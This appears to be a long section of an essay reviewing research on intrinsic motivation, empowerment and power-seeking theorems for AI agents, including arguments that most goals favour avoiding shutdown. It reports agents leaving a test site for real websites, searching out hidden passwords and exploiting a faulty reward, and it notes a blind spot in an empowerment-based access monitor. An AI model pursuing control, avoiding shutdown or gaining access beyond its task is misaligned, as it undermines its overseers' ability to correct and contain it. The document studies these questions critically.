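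Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, approached the problem by adding a constraint. The agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone:

maximise J(task + intrinsic), subject to J(task) = the highest possible J(task)

where J is the expected return. Nobody knows the highest possible value in advance, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the two. If the curious policy earns less from the task than the other one, the method gives the task reward more weight, and if it earns more, the task reward gets less.

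They illustrate the need for this with a small map that has a goal at the top and a corridor of dots at the bottom. The dots move every episode, so they stay novel. They distracted an ordinary curious agent, which did worse than an agent with no curiosity. Across 61 Atari games, an agent with a standard curiosity bonus beat an agent without one in only 49 per cent of comparisons. With the constraint, this rose to 65 per cent. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus, so the method may need adjusting for each bonus.

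None of these methods would have stopped the NetHack agent from drugging itself. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that an agent with an optimal policy can't "hack" a converted bonus by collecting it at the expense of the task. But the NetHack agent exploited the task reward itself. If a trick is the best way to earn a faulty task reward, a method that preserves the optimal policy will also preserve the trick.

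### Offering money to language models

Programmers can add a number to an agent's reward, and they can also describe a reward in a language model's instructions. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested how such descriptions affect five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral. All five are much older than today's leading models. The researchers gave them 1,305 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion, and asked them to rate their motivation for each from 0 to 100. Before some tasks, the researchers added a sentence, such as an offer of $1,000 for success or a statement that trying hard was pointless.

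The offer of money raised the models' stated motivation. When only one of two tasks came with the offer, the models chose it 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent when neither task did. If the sentence instead said that effort on one of the tasks was futile, they chose that task only 12.5 per cent of the time. Discouraging sentences consistently made the models' work worse, but encouraging ones improved it for only some models. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, which makes the performance results somewhat less reliable.

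Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, had already found no meaningful overall benefit from tips or threats on difficult test questions. They tested five models, including three of the same ones, and asked each question 25 times under each condition. Accuracy on some questions changed by more than 30 percentage points in either direction, but nobody could predict which. This may be why people who offer a model money once or twice become convinced that it works.

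Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but do not claim that the models experience it. The behaviour has a simpler explanation, at least in part. The models learned from text by people, who usually prefer a task that pays $1,000. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do. A model might also take the offer of money as a hint about which task the user cares about more.

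The study doesn't test crowding out, because the researchers never withdrew an offer. After each task, they asked the models how motivated they would be to do a similar one, but only when no money had been offered. To copy Deci's design, the researchers would have to offer money for several tasks, announce that it had run out, and then let the model choose between more of the same and something else. Even then, they would be testing how a model responds to being told about pay, since the promise of $1,000 does not change its weights. To find out whether a training reward can weaken an existing tendency, they would have to train a model with an extra reward, continue training it without that reward, and compare it with a model that had never received the extra reward.

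## Agents that maximise their own control over the future

The learners described so far got their rewards from things like food, money, scores and novelty, and any control they gained was a side effect. A programmer can also reward an agent for control itself, which gives it an acquisitive drive by design. Experiments with such agents can show how the drive affects behaviour and whether it helps an agent learn, but they can't show that every learner needs one, because the drive was built in.

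Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted one utility function that would suit any agent with sensors and a way to act, instead of the separate functions that researchers had been designing and adjusting for each task. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) explains that the aim was to unify seemingly unrelated drives, such as accumulating money, becoming a gang leader and keeping one's blood sugar steady, which all help a creature stay in control of its surroundings.

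Empowerment is a kind of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another on average. Suppose a woman sets a lamp to one of four brightness levels, each equally often, while a man in the street watches her window. If the lamp works, he can tell which level she chose, which gives him two bits of information because two yes-or-no answers can identify one of four possibilities. If the bulb has blown, he learns nothing about her choice.

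With empowerment, the agent sends the signal and also receives it. Its empowerment is the most that its actions can reveal about what it will observe later:

E = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is what the agent observes after the last one, I is mutual information and H is uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is high when many outcomes are possible. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, so subtracting it removes whatever is due to chance. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does. Engineers call such a maximum the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line.

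### Counting the places an agent can reach

When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent on a grid might be able to move in four directions or stay put. If it looks two steps ahead, it has 25 possible sequences of moves, but many end in the same cell. Going up and then left, for example, leads to the same place as going left and then up.

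| Where the agent stands | Cells it can reach in two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 |
| Against a wall | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| In the middle of a one-wide corridor | 5 | 2.32 |
| At the end of a one-wide corridor | 3 | 1.58 |
| Walled in on every side | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises empowerment would leave the dead end, walk along the corridor and move into the open. Once it was two cells from every wall, no other cell would be better, so it would have no reason to move. Its empowerment is high there because it could reach thirteen cells, whether or not it ever visits them.

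The same arithmetic shows what the agent would acquire. Suppose a locked door at the end of the corridor leads to more corridor, and a key opens it without using up a step. An agent at the door could reach five cells with the key instead of three, so its empowerment would rise from 1.58 to 2.32 bits. It would have a reason to carry the key even if it never went through the door. A second key to the same door would add nothing unless the agent's observations included what it was carrying, in which case keeping two keys, one or none would count as different outcomes. How much the agent hoards therefore depends partly on what its designer counts as an outcome.

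Chance lowers empowerment. If a gale blew the agent into one of the thirteen cells at random, whatever it did, its future would be just as varied but its empowerment would be zero. For the same reason, it would gain no empowerment from watching television static, which can trap a curious agent. But a screen that displayed the agent's last two moves would give the agent 4.64 bits of empowerment, more than standing in the open, because each of the 25 possible sequences would produce a different picture. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that a mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world, as does a command in a text world that repeats whatever the agent types. He suggests measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its own observations.

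### What these agents do in simulations

Salge and colleagues put an empowerment-maximising agent in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft, where it could alter the world as well as move through it. They measured empowerment only as the agent's control over its own future position. Agents with different bodies built noticeably different worlds. When there were hazards, the agent first ensured its survival and then made more of the world accessible. It received no separate reward for building or staying alive.

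Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, lists more examples. Agents driven by empowerment or a similar measure have moved to the centres of rooms and mazes, used keys, blocked off lava, escaped predators, and pushed blocks to clear a room. Some learned to run, hop and flip. These examples are good evidence that a drive for control can produce sensible behaviour without a task. They also fit the acquisition claim's picture of a learner, since keys and cleared floors are resources. But the list mixes empowerment with several related measures, and Cannell says that the worlds are simple and that many agents started with a model of how their world worked.

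Exact calculation soon becomes impossible in larger worlds. With five actions and a horizon of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences to consider. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende published a way round this in 2015, using what statisticians call a variational method. A second network looks at where the agent started and where it ended up, and guesses what the agent did in between. If the guesses are good, the actions must have had distinguishable effects. The estimate is the average of

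log q(a | s, s′) − log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability with which the agent chose the actions a, and q is the probability that the network gives to those actions after seeing the result. Suppose the agent picks evenly among four routes that lead to four different rooms. The true value is two bits. If the network gives the correct route a probability of only 0.5 each time, the estimate is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. A poor guesser misses real differences, so on average the estimate is never above the true value, and the gap closes as the guesser improves. The agent can then receive the estimate as a reward.

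### Rewarding a varied future

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a similar principle based on physics. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards whatever state leaves the most possible futures:

F = T ∇S

Here S is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow over some period, ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push. A particle in a box would drift towards the middle, because walls block many of the paths that begin near them. An empowerment-maximising agent would also go there. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, notes that a generalised version of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step corresponds formally to a controlled version of Wissner-Gross and Freer's force. Path entropy and empowerment can differ when chance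 is involved, because empowerment subtracts the variety that the gale creates, while path entropy includes it.

Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona rewards variety in what an agent actually does. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to make its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. In the version they usually simulate, only actions count, and the reward for each step is

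−log π(aₜ | sₜ)

so the agent earns more for an action that its policy was unlikely to choose. An agent that chooses evenly among five moves earns an average of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying on like this forever is worth 23.2 bits. A dead agent has only one thing it can do, which is to stay where it is, so it earns nothing. The agent therefore looks for food in order to keep moving about. This reverses the usual explanation of exploration, in which animals explore because it helps them find food.

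*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) compared this agent with an empowerment agent and with one based on active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions that should lead to states it prefers and reduce its uncertainty about the world. Here, the active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. The agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sites in two opposite corners. Each agent could store up to 30 units of energy and used one at each step. Food supplied 15 units, but an agent had to visit a site to find out whether it had any.

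The occupancy agent travelled between the two sites, wandering widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and heading for food when it had less. The active inference agent settled near one site and lived a long time. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made its choices more random, it explored more but died sooner. At one setting, the two agents were about equally random and lived for similar lengths of time, but the occupancy agent travelled between the sites 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent.

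The empowerment agent also stayed near one food site. This may reflect its planning more than its drive, because it looked only five steps ahead and the opposite corner was eight steps away. Looking ten steps ahead would have taken too much computing time. The comparison doesn't settle how acquisitive any of these agents would be, since none could store more than 30 units. The agents also had to keep track of which sites had food but didn't have to learn how their world worked, because the researchers computed each policy in advance from the full rules of the grid.

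Kiefer has a more basic objection to maximum occupancy. The agents avoid death because the simulation defines death as a state with no variety. Physically, however, death breaks down the boundary between a body and its surroundings, which increases entropy. An agent that maximised only variety should therefore seek death. Moreno-Bote's group can answer that a dead agent takes no actions, however much its atoms move about. But this answer requires the agent to distinguish its own actions from all other events and to value only the continuation of those actions. Kiefer thinks this distinction supplies an implicit constraint to stay alive, which would mean that the survival instinct doesn't come from maximising variety alone.

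### Is empowerment all a learner needs?

Cannell argues that some mixture of curiosity and empowerment is necessary and sufficient for a powerful learning agent, though not for a safe one. He treats the two as closely related and is unsure which is the better model of human learning. If he is right, the acquisition claim is more or less true, and any capable AI will have a drive towards control.

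Cannell argues that evolution had to supply a goal nearer than having children, which is decades away for a newborn and too far ahead for its brain to plan for. The nearer goal had to serve almost any later one. Knowledge, wealth, health and status all give a person more options. Cannell doesn't think drives such as hunger could train a brain, because they are satisfied too quickly. A general drive for control would lead a baby to learn to move its limbs and then to influence its parents, whose moods greatly affect its life. In this account, the desire for status doesn't need to be innate, because status is mostly influence over other people. He makes an exception for sex and for the care of relatives.

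Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, replied in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He agrees that people do many things that increase their empowerment, but he doesn't think infants can work out which actions will do so. Even adults often don't know. Someone with a quick temper may gain power because others learn not to cross him, even if he never thought of his temper as useful. Byrnes argues that evolution instead supplied many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, which together approximate a drive for empowerment. People then learn from experience that certain things are useful. Byrnes, for example, likes money because he has used it to get other things he likes.

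Byrnes also gives the example of someone deciding whether to put a set of lock picks in his pocket, which might get him through a locked door or get him arrested. Whether they empower him depends on where he will be that afternoon, and a newborn knows much less than he does about what lies ahead. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms, unlike human babies, although flapping is useless to both at that age. Byrnes thinks this suggests innate drives for particular movements. Cannell replies that the arms are built differently, and that an agent maximising its options in a bat's body would end up flapping. He adds that empowerment is always relative to what a learner already knows, so a baby would begin by seeking control of its limbs and voice.

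That reply works for limbs, where a baby can see the effect of a movement at once, but less well for anything with a distant payoff. Byrnes's explanation has the same weakness as Harlow's manipulation drive, since a long enough list of innate drives can explain almost any behaviour. Byrnes thinks the complete list might take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell has said that this sounds reasonable, so their views of human nature are closer than their slogans suggest.

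Curiosity and empowerment aren't necessary for all capable learning. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go with no reward except the result of the game, and Rentschler and Roberts's agent learned to explore slot machines without a bonus for doing so. These agents may have explored because information was useful to them, as Cannell could argue, but then exploration was a means to winning and didn't need its own drive. The results from Montezuma's Revenge support the narrower claim that an exploration bonus can help enormously when rewards are rare.

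It is also doubtful that maximising empowerment is sufficient. To calculate its empowerment, an agent must already be able to predict what its actions will do. Salge and colleagues gave their agent an exact model of its world for this reason. Without one, they write, an agent might be unable to predict what its actions would do in an area it hadn't explored, so the area would look as uncontrollable as real noise. An agent that maximised its estimated empowerment would then avoid the area, even though exploring it and learning would leave the agent better off in the long run.

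Cannell recognises the problem and concludes that a new agent must first be curious. He calls curiosity a subgoal of empowerment, because better predictions lead to more control later. But an agent that can't yet calculate empowerment can't derive a subgoal from it, so evolution or a programmer would have to supply the curiosity separately. Curiosity alone isn't always enough, since Burda and colleagues' purely curious agents did worse than random play in some Atari games.

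Controlling the world may also conflict more deeply with learning from it. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) describes a proof by the AI researcher David Abel that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity at once. Plasticity is the reverse of empowerment, roughly how much an agent's observations influence its actions. A learner needs plasticity, because otherwise experience couldn't change its behaviour. The proof doesn't rule out an agent having plenty of both, but it counts against equating a drive for maximum control with a drive to learn.

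One way to tell a drive for control from other drives is to see whether a learner ever spends what it has gathered. Cannell accepts that an agent maximising only long-term empowerment would never pay $100 for a nice meal if it could keep the money and the options that come with it. People do pay for nice meals, so they may have a drive for control among others, but much of their saving and striving also fits Byrnes's view that money is for buying things.

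### Is an ideal learner bound to seek power?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) takes a mathematical approach, starting from AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weighs each by how well it fits the agent's experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could carry out this calculation. A later version, Self-AIXI, avoids some of the planning by predicting its own behaviour with ζ, a weighted mixture of possible policies that it updates as it acts.

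Their argument has three steps. They first add to Self-AIXI's objective a term that measures the distance between ζ and the best policy, π*. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then show that the same distance appears in the variational estimate of empowerment:

estimated empowerment = true empowerment − D(π* ‖ ζ)

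Finally, they point out that D falls to zero as Self-AIXI learns, which raises the estimate. They conclude that an ideal learner maximises its empowerment simply by improving its policy. It would then seek power both intrinsically, to keep its options open, and instrumentally, to get reward.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because reducing D closes the gap between the estimate and the true value, but the true value needn't change. For example, an agent stuck at the end of the corridor has a true empowerment of 1.58 bits. If D is 0.6 bits at first, its estimated empowerment is 0.98 bits. After much learning, D falls to zero and the estimate rises to 1.58 bits, but the agent can still reach only three cells.

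The second step also has a problem. In the usual variational method, the network infers the agent's actions from their outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi replace those inferences with ζ and π*, but a policy chooses each action before the outcome is known. The agreement between two policies therefore does not measure how well an outcome reveals the actions that caused it.

The difficulty is clearer in the paper's appendix, where Hayashi and Takahashi explain that the added term doesn't change which policy is optimal and that Self-AIXI still ends up performing as well as AIXI. AIXI maximises only reward, so it would sit in a small room forever if that were the most rewarding thing it could do. Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, and they correctly say that an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the one with more control.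 But AIXI would prefer that region only if it expected the extra control to bring more reward later, which is instrumental power-seeking.

The paper is right that power-seeking can be intrinsic, since a programmer can reward an agent for empowerment. But it doesn't show that learning well produces such a motive. Whether most rewards make control useful as a means is a separate question, which researchers have studied by averaging over many possible goals.

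### How much control language-model agents have

Researchers can also measure empowerment in agents not trained to maximise it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, did this with language models that play text games, browse websites and use software tools. They wanted a measure of general ability that didn't require people to write a long list of tasks. They reasoned that if rewards are equally likely to be in any state, an agent that can steer towards more states should collect more rewards on average.

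Their method compares two predictions of what the agent will observe later. The first uses only the agent's present situation, and the second also uses the action it has just taken. Suppose an observation has a probability of 10 per cent under the first prediction and 40 per cent under the second. The action then contributes log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = 2 bits of influence over that outcome. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, so different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. In small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three rods, the estimates closely matched values that the researchers could calculate directly.

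Agents with higher empowerment usually did better at their tasks. When the researchers stopped asking the models to reason step by step before acting, estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in one grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance fell too. They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and a model from the Qwen family on copies of real websites. On three kinds of site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. They found no clear relationship on a fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because those tasks depended on reasoning about prices. The correlation was only 0.39 when they pooled all the sites. They tested only a few models, all well behind today's best.

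In the exceptions, agents scored high for reasons other than doing their tasks well. In 40 per cent of its attempts at tasks on a copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test site for real websites, where it found a great variety of pages and did none of its work. In a test of customer service for a shop, small models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Because their actions affected what they saw next, the method gave them high empowerment, although they failed at nearly everything.

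In the test most relevant to power-seeking, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its tasks. When GPT-4o could remember its previous step, it logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative on average, but the estimate can.) Most of the difference came from the password, since a correct username is useless without it.

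Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains more access than it should, which seems useful because nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. But the measure doesn't show whether the agent desires that access. These agents had tasks they couldn't do without logging in, so their behaviour shows, at most, power-seeking as a means of completing them. An agent that searched for passwords its task didn't need would be evidence of an acquisitive drive.

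A monitor based on this measure would also underestimate the influence of an agent that behaves predictably. Empowerment in its original sense depends on everything an agent could do, but Song and colleagues measure the influence of what it actually does under its own policy. If an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, knowing the action adds nothing to the prediction, so its score there is zero. An agent that broke into the administration panel at every opportunity could therefore score lower at that moment than one that did so half the time.

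## Small decision problems in which most goals favour keeping options open

An agent that gets no reward for having options may still gather them, because they help it get something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the well-known example that an agent can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Money, information and computing power also help with almost any task. Bostrom called such things convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue them. They aren't drives like hunger, despite Omohundro's title, because the agent wants to survive only so that it can fetch the coffee.

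Bostrom also holds that an intelligent agent could have any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. She might only want to calculate the digits of π. Bostrom argues that even an agent like that would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats, including people. He therefore agrees with Pinker that being smart is different from wanting to dominate, but still expects some of the behaviour that a desire to dominate would produce.

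### One state on the left, three on the right

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a final state and stays there forever. If it goes right, it enters a room with three doors, each leading to a different final state where it would also stay forever. The rewards of the four final states are independent random numbers from the same distribution, say between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about the reward it receives in the long run.

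The agent will head for whichever final state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so

P(right is optimal) = 3/4.

With nine doors, the figure would be 9/10. If the state on the left represents the agent being switched off, most reward functions give the agent a reason to stay on.

This agent goes right because it knows its rewards and its favourite state is there, not because it likes having options. It then walks through one door and gives up the other two. Three-quarters is the share of all possible goals that favour going right, and no agent with one of those goals has to value having a choice.

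The result depends on the agent choosing the door. If a die picked the door, the agent would compare the left state with an average of the three on the right, and right would be better for only half of reward functions. The result also depends on the agent's patience. An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the left state with the room itself. If the room's reward comes from the same distribution, each direction is better for half of reward functions.

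### Measuring power by averaging over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved general versions of this result for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the opposing view, that people fear power-seeking AI because they imagine it to be like themselves.

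They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest return the agent can get starting from state s with discount factor γ, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the total over all future steps into something like a reward per step.

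At the left-hand state in the example, the agent can only stay, so its POWER is the average of one random number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5. In the room on the right, it can choose the best of three such numbers, which averages 0.75.

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER captures some kinds of control that empowerment misses. For example, suppose that two restaurants each offer two starters and two desserts. One lets diners combine them freely, while the other has set menus that pair each starter with a different dessert. At each course, the diner's earlier choices can lead to either of two dishes, so empowerment is one bit in both restaurants. But if a diner's enjoyment of each dish is a random number between 0 and 1, total enjoyment of the best available meal averages 1.33 with free choice and 1.23 with set menus.

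### The symmetry argument

Independent random rewards are a special case, and Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on one distribution. They therefore started with an arbitrary reward function and considered every way of rearranging its rewards among the states.

Suppose the four final rewards are 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and six of these put the 10 on the left. Swapping the 10 with the reward of any of the three states on the right makes right the better direction. The six assignments allow three swaps each, and every swap gives a different result, so 18 assignments favour right and six favour left. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

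In larger problems, the theorem requires the options on the right to include a copy of those on the left, identical except for the state labels. Relabelling the states then pairs every reward function that favours left with one that favours right. This guarantees that at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left, but not how large the difference is.

Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to shutdown. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. For any particular state where it could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is such a state, and the agent cannot leave it, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of rewarding the final outcome favour dodging the nearest ghost, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

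These theorems are about staying in operation and keeping options available. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The acquisition claim depends on something like this conjecture, because an agent can avoid being switched off without collecting anything.

An action can also give an agent more POWER without being optimal for most reward functions. In one of their small environments, going north gives a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east gives 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Similarly, a hub airport offers more destinations, but most travellers do better with a direct flight to the place they want.

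### Agents that don't choose optimally

Real agents rarely find the best policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument doesn't require them to. They call a decision-making method retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the settings might be the rewards.

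Their simplest example reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Two make death the best outcome, and four favour a fruit. The argument also works for agents that don't maximise utility. Suppose an agent reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It still avoids death on five of the six settings. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

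Turner and Tadepalli also quantify the tendency. If each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n different rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In the fork example, n is 3.

They then consider Montezuma's Revenge, the game with many rooms that curious agents explored. DQN, an early method for training game players with deep neural networks, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the value of objects elsewhere can't affect what it learns. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the first room contains a key and one of the others a sword. If the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more to it than the sword. Swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli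 conclude that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, so the tendency to keep options open should grow with capability.

This seems plausible, because a training method that works for only one goal is not much use. But the claim is about what a method could produce with different rewards. A developer trains each system with particular rewards, so two systems from the same retargetable method may behave in opposite ways.

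The theorem can also give opposite results for the same move in this game, depending on whether rewards are attached to actions or to the screens that follow. At the start, the player can go down, up, left or right, or jump. If each action has its own reward, four times as many reward functions favour one of the other actions as favour going down. But if the rewards are attached to screens and every other action kills the player, most reward functions favour going down, because it is the only way to reach thousands of later screens.

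### Are goals spread evenly over outcomes?

The theorems about optimal agents assume that the agent can fully observe a finite set of states and that each state has a fixed reward. The retargetability results relax some of these assumptions. But both sets of results define "most" by counting every rearrangement of a reward function equally, as if a goal and its scrambled versions were equally likely to occur.

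Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers don't choose reward functions this way. We can't predict what will happen given the choices developers actually make by counting possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

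Thorstad (2026) gives a human example in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but that doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

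He also shows that the count depends on how we describe the world. Suppose the state on the left of the fork is shutdown, and an engineer replaces it with a sealed room where the agent can count sheep in nine different ways. With nine final states on the left and three on the right, left is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions if rewards are independent. If the theorems predicted behaviour directly, developers could make AI safe by giving it enough different things to do in a sealed room.

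One could reply that a sensible agent would see nine kinds of sheep-counting as much the same. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this gives up the assumption behind the original result. Whoever counts the outcomes must first decide which differences matter to the agent, and that requires knowing something about its goals. A defender of the theorems can still argue that most goals people would give an AI concern the world outside the sealed room. That is probably true, but it is a fact about the goals people choose and doesn't follow from the symmetry argument.

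### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate when arguing about AI risk. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many goals, the second is that many agents would pursue power, and the third and strongest is that they would pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

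The theorems partly address this objection, because a reward function can include scruples. A man who hates robbing banks gives a low reward to every future in which he has robbed one, and his optimal policy reflects that. But if goals are spread evenly, a taste for robbery is as likely as a distaste for it. Resolving the bank example therefore requires knowing which goals training actually produces.

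Thorstad expects capable systems to learn decent goals because language models already understand morality fairly well. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model that rejects such a plan in conversation might still take more access than it needs when it has a task and tools. Researchers can measure that behaviour directly in trained language models.

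Gallow grants the assumption that an agent's desires are random and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take time and he might fail. If an agent only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

He then works out which choices Sia would tend to favour if her desires were random. In a single choice between two actions, with no later decisions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions do. This fits the version of the fork in which a die picks the door. When there are more actions or later decisions, he finds that her choices are biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards having more choices later.

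The bias against chance comes from averaging. When an action could have several results, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected value is rarely the highest of the available actions. An action with one certain result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow measures how concentrated an action's probabilities are by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. One certain result scores 1, and four equally likely results score √(4 × (1/4)²) = 0.5.

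None of these biases is the same as seeking resources or survival. If Sia's presence in the world would be novel and disruptive, staying alive might leave more to chance than dying. Having more choices later also differs from having power in the ordinary sense. Someone locked in a library with ten thousand books has more choices about what to do next than a general who must either attack or retreat, but the general has more power.

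Gallow's result supports the fork example, since going right brings another choice, but it gives much less support to the idea that random goals lead to hoarding. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

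### When more power is better for almost any goal

Tarsney looks for the part of Bostrom's thesis that survives these objections. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if the set of lotteries available to it is larger in some well-defined way.

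Suppose an agent can do everything in one situation that it can do in another, plus something extra. If its goals are random, it is more likely to choose the first situation. If the extra options let it improve on the others in every direction, it will almost certainly choose the first situation, and may accept some risk to get there. Survival roughly fits the weaker condition, because a dead agent can no longer affect the world, and a living one can usually get the same result by doing nothing.

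In real choices, gaining one ability often means losing another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

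| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't usefully say which situation gives an agent more power until we know more about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, whereas a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of getting the only outcome it likes.

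There is an exception for agents close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than absolute power, and unless it is indifferent to everything, it will prefer absolute power to most other situations. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The usefulness of power may therefore predict a future AI's behaviour fairly well if the AI has a good chance of taking control of everything, but it predicts little if the AI is one agent among many and seeking power is risky and closes off other things it wants.

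This seems the most accurate account of what the mathematics supports, but it doesn't show that one agent's power must come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If people and machines want different things and won't defer to each other, though, one could gain power at the other's expense.

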